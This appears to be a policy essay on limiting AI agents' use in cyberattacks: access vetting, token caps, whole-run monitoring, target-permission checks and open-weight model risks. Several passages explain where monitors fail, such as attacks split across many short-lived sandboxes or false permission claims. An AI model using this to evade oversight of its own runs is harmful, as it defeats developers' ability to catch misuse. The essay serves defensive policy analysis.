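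OpenAI has extended vetting from specialised models to general ones. Customers need only Blue-level access to get fewer refusals from GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model. For the same from the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, also a general model, they need Red, the level that gives access to the specialised GPT-5.6 Cyber.

Vetting takes time and leaves some people out. In *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic promises applicants a decision or a request for more information within about seven business days. Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes getting approval a few days after a block. That is fast enough for planned research but may be too slow during an attack. The Hugging Face intruders moved through several internal systems over a single weekend. Independent researchers can apply only for the lowest level at Anthropic and for Blue at OpenAI.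 The Frontier Model Forum notes that small organisations may lack the staff to meet strict requirements and that dishonest applicants can fabricate credentials.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) raises a concern about competition, because AI companies now help decide which security firms get the best tools. The US government also has a say, since it joins Anthropic in reviewing every new organisation for the company's highest level of access. Anthropic also considers whether someone could force an applicant to hand over that access.

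Another problem is the number of people who need access. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will likely need the most advanced security tools. Even at 200,000, the roughly 200 organisations in Glasswing would be only one in a thousand of those who need them.

Developers can help more defenders by giving them a model's results without access to the model. Anthropic (2026) offers open-source projects free scans by its strongest models. It also lets approved firms do security work for customers, who receive a report or repaired code but never use the model. This works for regular checks but is less suited to an emergency in which investigators need to direct the agent as they learn more.

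### Limiting long runs

Of these safeguards, only limits on tokens, computing power or parallel agents directly target persistence. When an agent reaches a limit, the developer stops it or pauses it for review. This approach assumes that a serious attack takes more sustained work than most legitimate tasks.

Existing usage limits don't control how long an agent can persist. Anthropic's weekly allowance for Mythos 5.1 on individual Max plans, for example, controls cost and demand, but subscribers can buy more usage.

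No model has completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a developer could stop that attack within a single run by capping every run at 25 million. But AISI found that the number of tokens a task needs grows with the time it takes a human, in much the same way for software and hacking. A software project that takes an expert 20 hours may need as many tokens as the attack, and the cap would stop it too. If newer models needed fewer tokens, the developer would have to lower the cap, which would block even more legitimate work.

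The token count can't separate the two, so the developer has to look at other features of the run.

| | Attack on a company | Software project | Authorised penetration test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 30 million or more | 30 million or more | 30 million or more |
| Target | another organisation's machines | the user's own code and test machines | the client's machines |
| Permission | none | the user owns the project | written permission from the client |
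| Typical actions | stealing passwords, moving between machines, taking data | editing code, running tests | much the same as in an attack |

The type of action separates the attack from the software project, but to separate it from the penetration test, the developer also needs to know whether the user has permission to attack the target. It could ask customers to prove that they control a system before an agent may attack it, or to upload a client's written permission. OpenAI advises Daybreak customers to define the authorised systems and actions in advance and to use permission settings that enforce those limits. A long software project could then run without interruption, while an agent that tried to enter an unlisted machine would trigger a review after a few thousand tokens. These checks wouldn't be foolproof, because a user can lie about permission and an agent may reach an unlisted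 machine through an approved one.

Reviewing the whole run helps when each step looks harmless. Reading a configuration file, finding a password and logging in to another machine are all normal in system administration. An agent that repeats these steps across 20 machines and then copies a database is much more suspicious. The Frontier Model Forum recommends monitoring use over time for this reason, but warns that human review is slow and that it is hard to avoid flagging legitimate research.

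Even an accurate review can raise many false alarms. Suppose one in 10,000 long runs is an attack, and the review catches every attack but wrongly flags 1% of legitimate runs. It would flag about 100 legitimate runs for every attack. If checking the target reduced that rate to 0.1%, the review would flag about 10. A strict token cap would stop all 9,999 legitimate runs along with the attack.

Long attacks give reviewers several chances to notice them. If each hourly review had a 30% chance of noticing an attack, reviewers would catch 83% of five-hour attacks and 99.5% of 15-hour attacks. Fifteen hours is roughly the median time GPT-6.2 Astra took on the Zero Energy range. These figures assume that each review is independent, but a reviewer who misunderstands the first hour may well misunderstand the rest.

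A limit on each run would also miss attacks spread across many short runs. Hugging Face describes many thousands of actions across a swarm of short-lived sandboxes (isolated computing environments). To catch such attacks, a developer would have to add up activity across an account, and perhaps across linked accounts. That would burden companies that legitimately run many agents in parallel, for example to test a large program.

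Monitoring also reduces privacy. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to check for misuse. It plans to let some customers store the data in their own systems, where automated monitoring would still run. OpenAI encourages Daybreak customers to use a narrower check, which reviews an action before the agent carries it out if the action needs special permissions. This can stop a destructive command, but it reveals less about where a long series of ordinary commands is heading.

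### Should developers restrict general agents?

Supporters of restrictions can point to recent attacks. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers exploited familiar kinds of weakness, but AI let them work faster, more cheaply and at a larger scale. If persistence is enough to make familiar weaknesses more dangerous, blocking only advanced exploit work leaves much of the problem unaddressed.

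But the NCSC attributes the rise largely to widely available hacking frameworks, which attackers use with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The frameworks were built for authorised testing and probably supply much of the technique. Restrictions on hosted agents wouldn't affect attackers who use open models, though better account checks might stop some resale.

Defenders need persistent agents too. David Chismon, a technology chief at the NCSC, argues that defenders already can't use AI as freely as attackers can. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months, and Anthropic says the bottleneck is now verifying, reporting and repairing them. Much of that is ordinary software work that requires agents to run for a long time. A general limit on agents would therefore slow defenders where they are already behind.

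Restricting exploit development would interfere less with repairs, although defenders sometimes need a working exploit to confirm that a flaw is serious. Hugging Face could not use commercial models when it needed them, but it says its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advises defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own systems before an attack.

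On this evidence, the case for limiting all long-running agents is weak, because the limits would clearly hinder defenders and many attackers could use other agents. There is a stronger case for restricting particular actions against unverified targets. That rule would apply whether an agent relied on specialised technique or simply kept trying, and it would not affect most software work.

### What changes with open-weight models

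Once a model's weights are released, controls on requests, users and runs work only if whoever runs the model chooses to apply them. The developer can no longer monitor use, ban an account or withdraw the model. AISI notes that training a model to refuse harmful requests can still help, but that people with the weights can often undo it easily. The cost of running the models isn't much of a barrier either. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.6.

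In July 2026, AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. For GLM-5.2, the estimated gap was 4 months on narrow hacking tasks and 7 months on cyber ranges. Defenders may therefore have slightly more time to prepare for open-weight models that carry out long attacks autonomously than for ones that help attackers with individual steps, though the evidence from the ranges is weaker.

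If the same lag applied to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in early September 2026, an open-weight model with similar hacking ability would arrive between January and April 2027. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will reproduce the recent large jumps. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models comparable to Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, or 8 to 14 months after it announced the model, which is slower than AISI's lag would imply.

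Filtering is more useful for open-weight models than for closed ones because its effect is built into the weights. But if general progress also improves hacking ability, a developer that withheld security training could still release a model that is good at hacking. The results from Opus 5, a closed model, support this for finding flaws, but the model was weaker at exploiting them, which suggests that withholding security practice might still delay the most dangerous step. Once the weights are public, though, other people can add security training or connect the model to a hacking framework that supplies the technique.

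An open-weight developer therefore has to make its main safety decision before release. It can give the model further security training and a strong scaffold, run long hacking tests, and keep the weights private if the result is too dangerous. It can't decide for its competitors, so the lag mainly gives defenders time to prepare. KBY Technologies reports that after the Zero Energy result in December, the NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install security updates within hours. Those measures help regardless of which model an attacker uses or how that model learned to hack.
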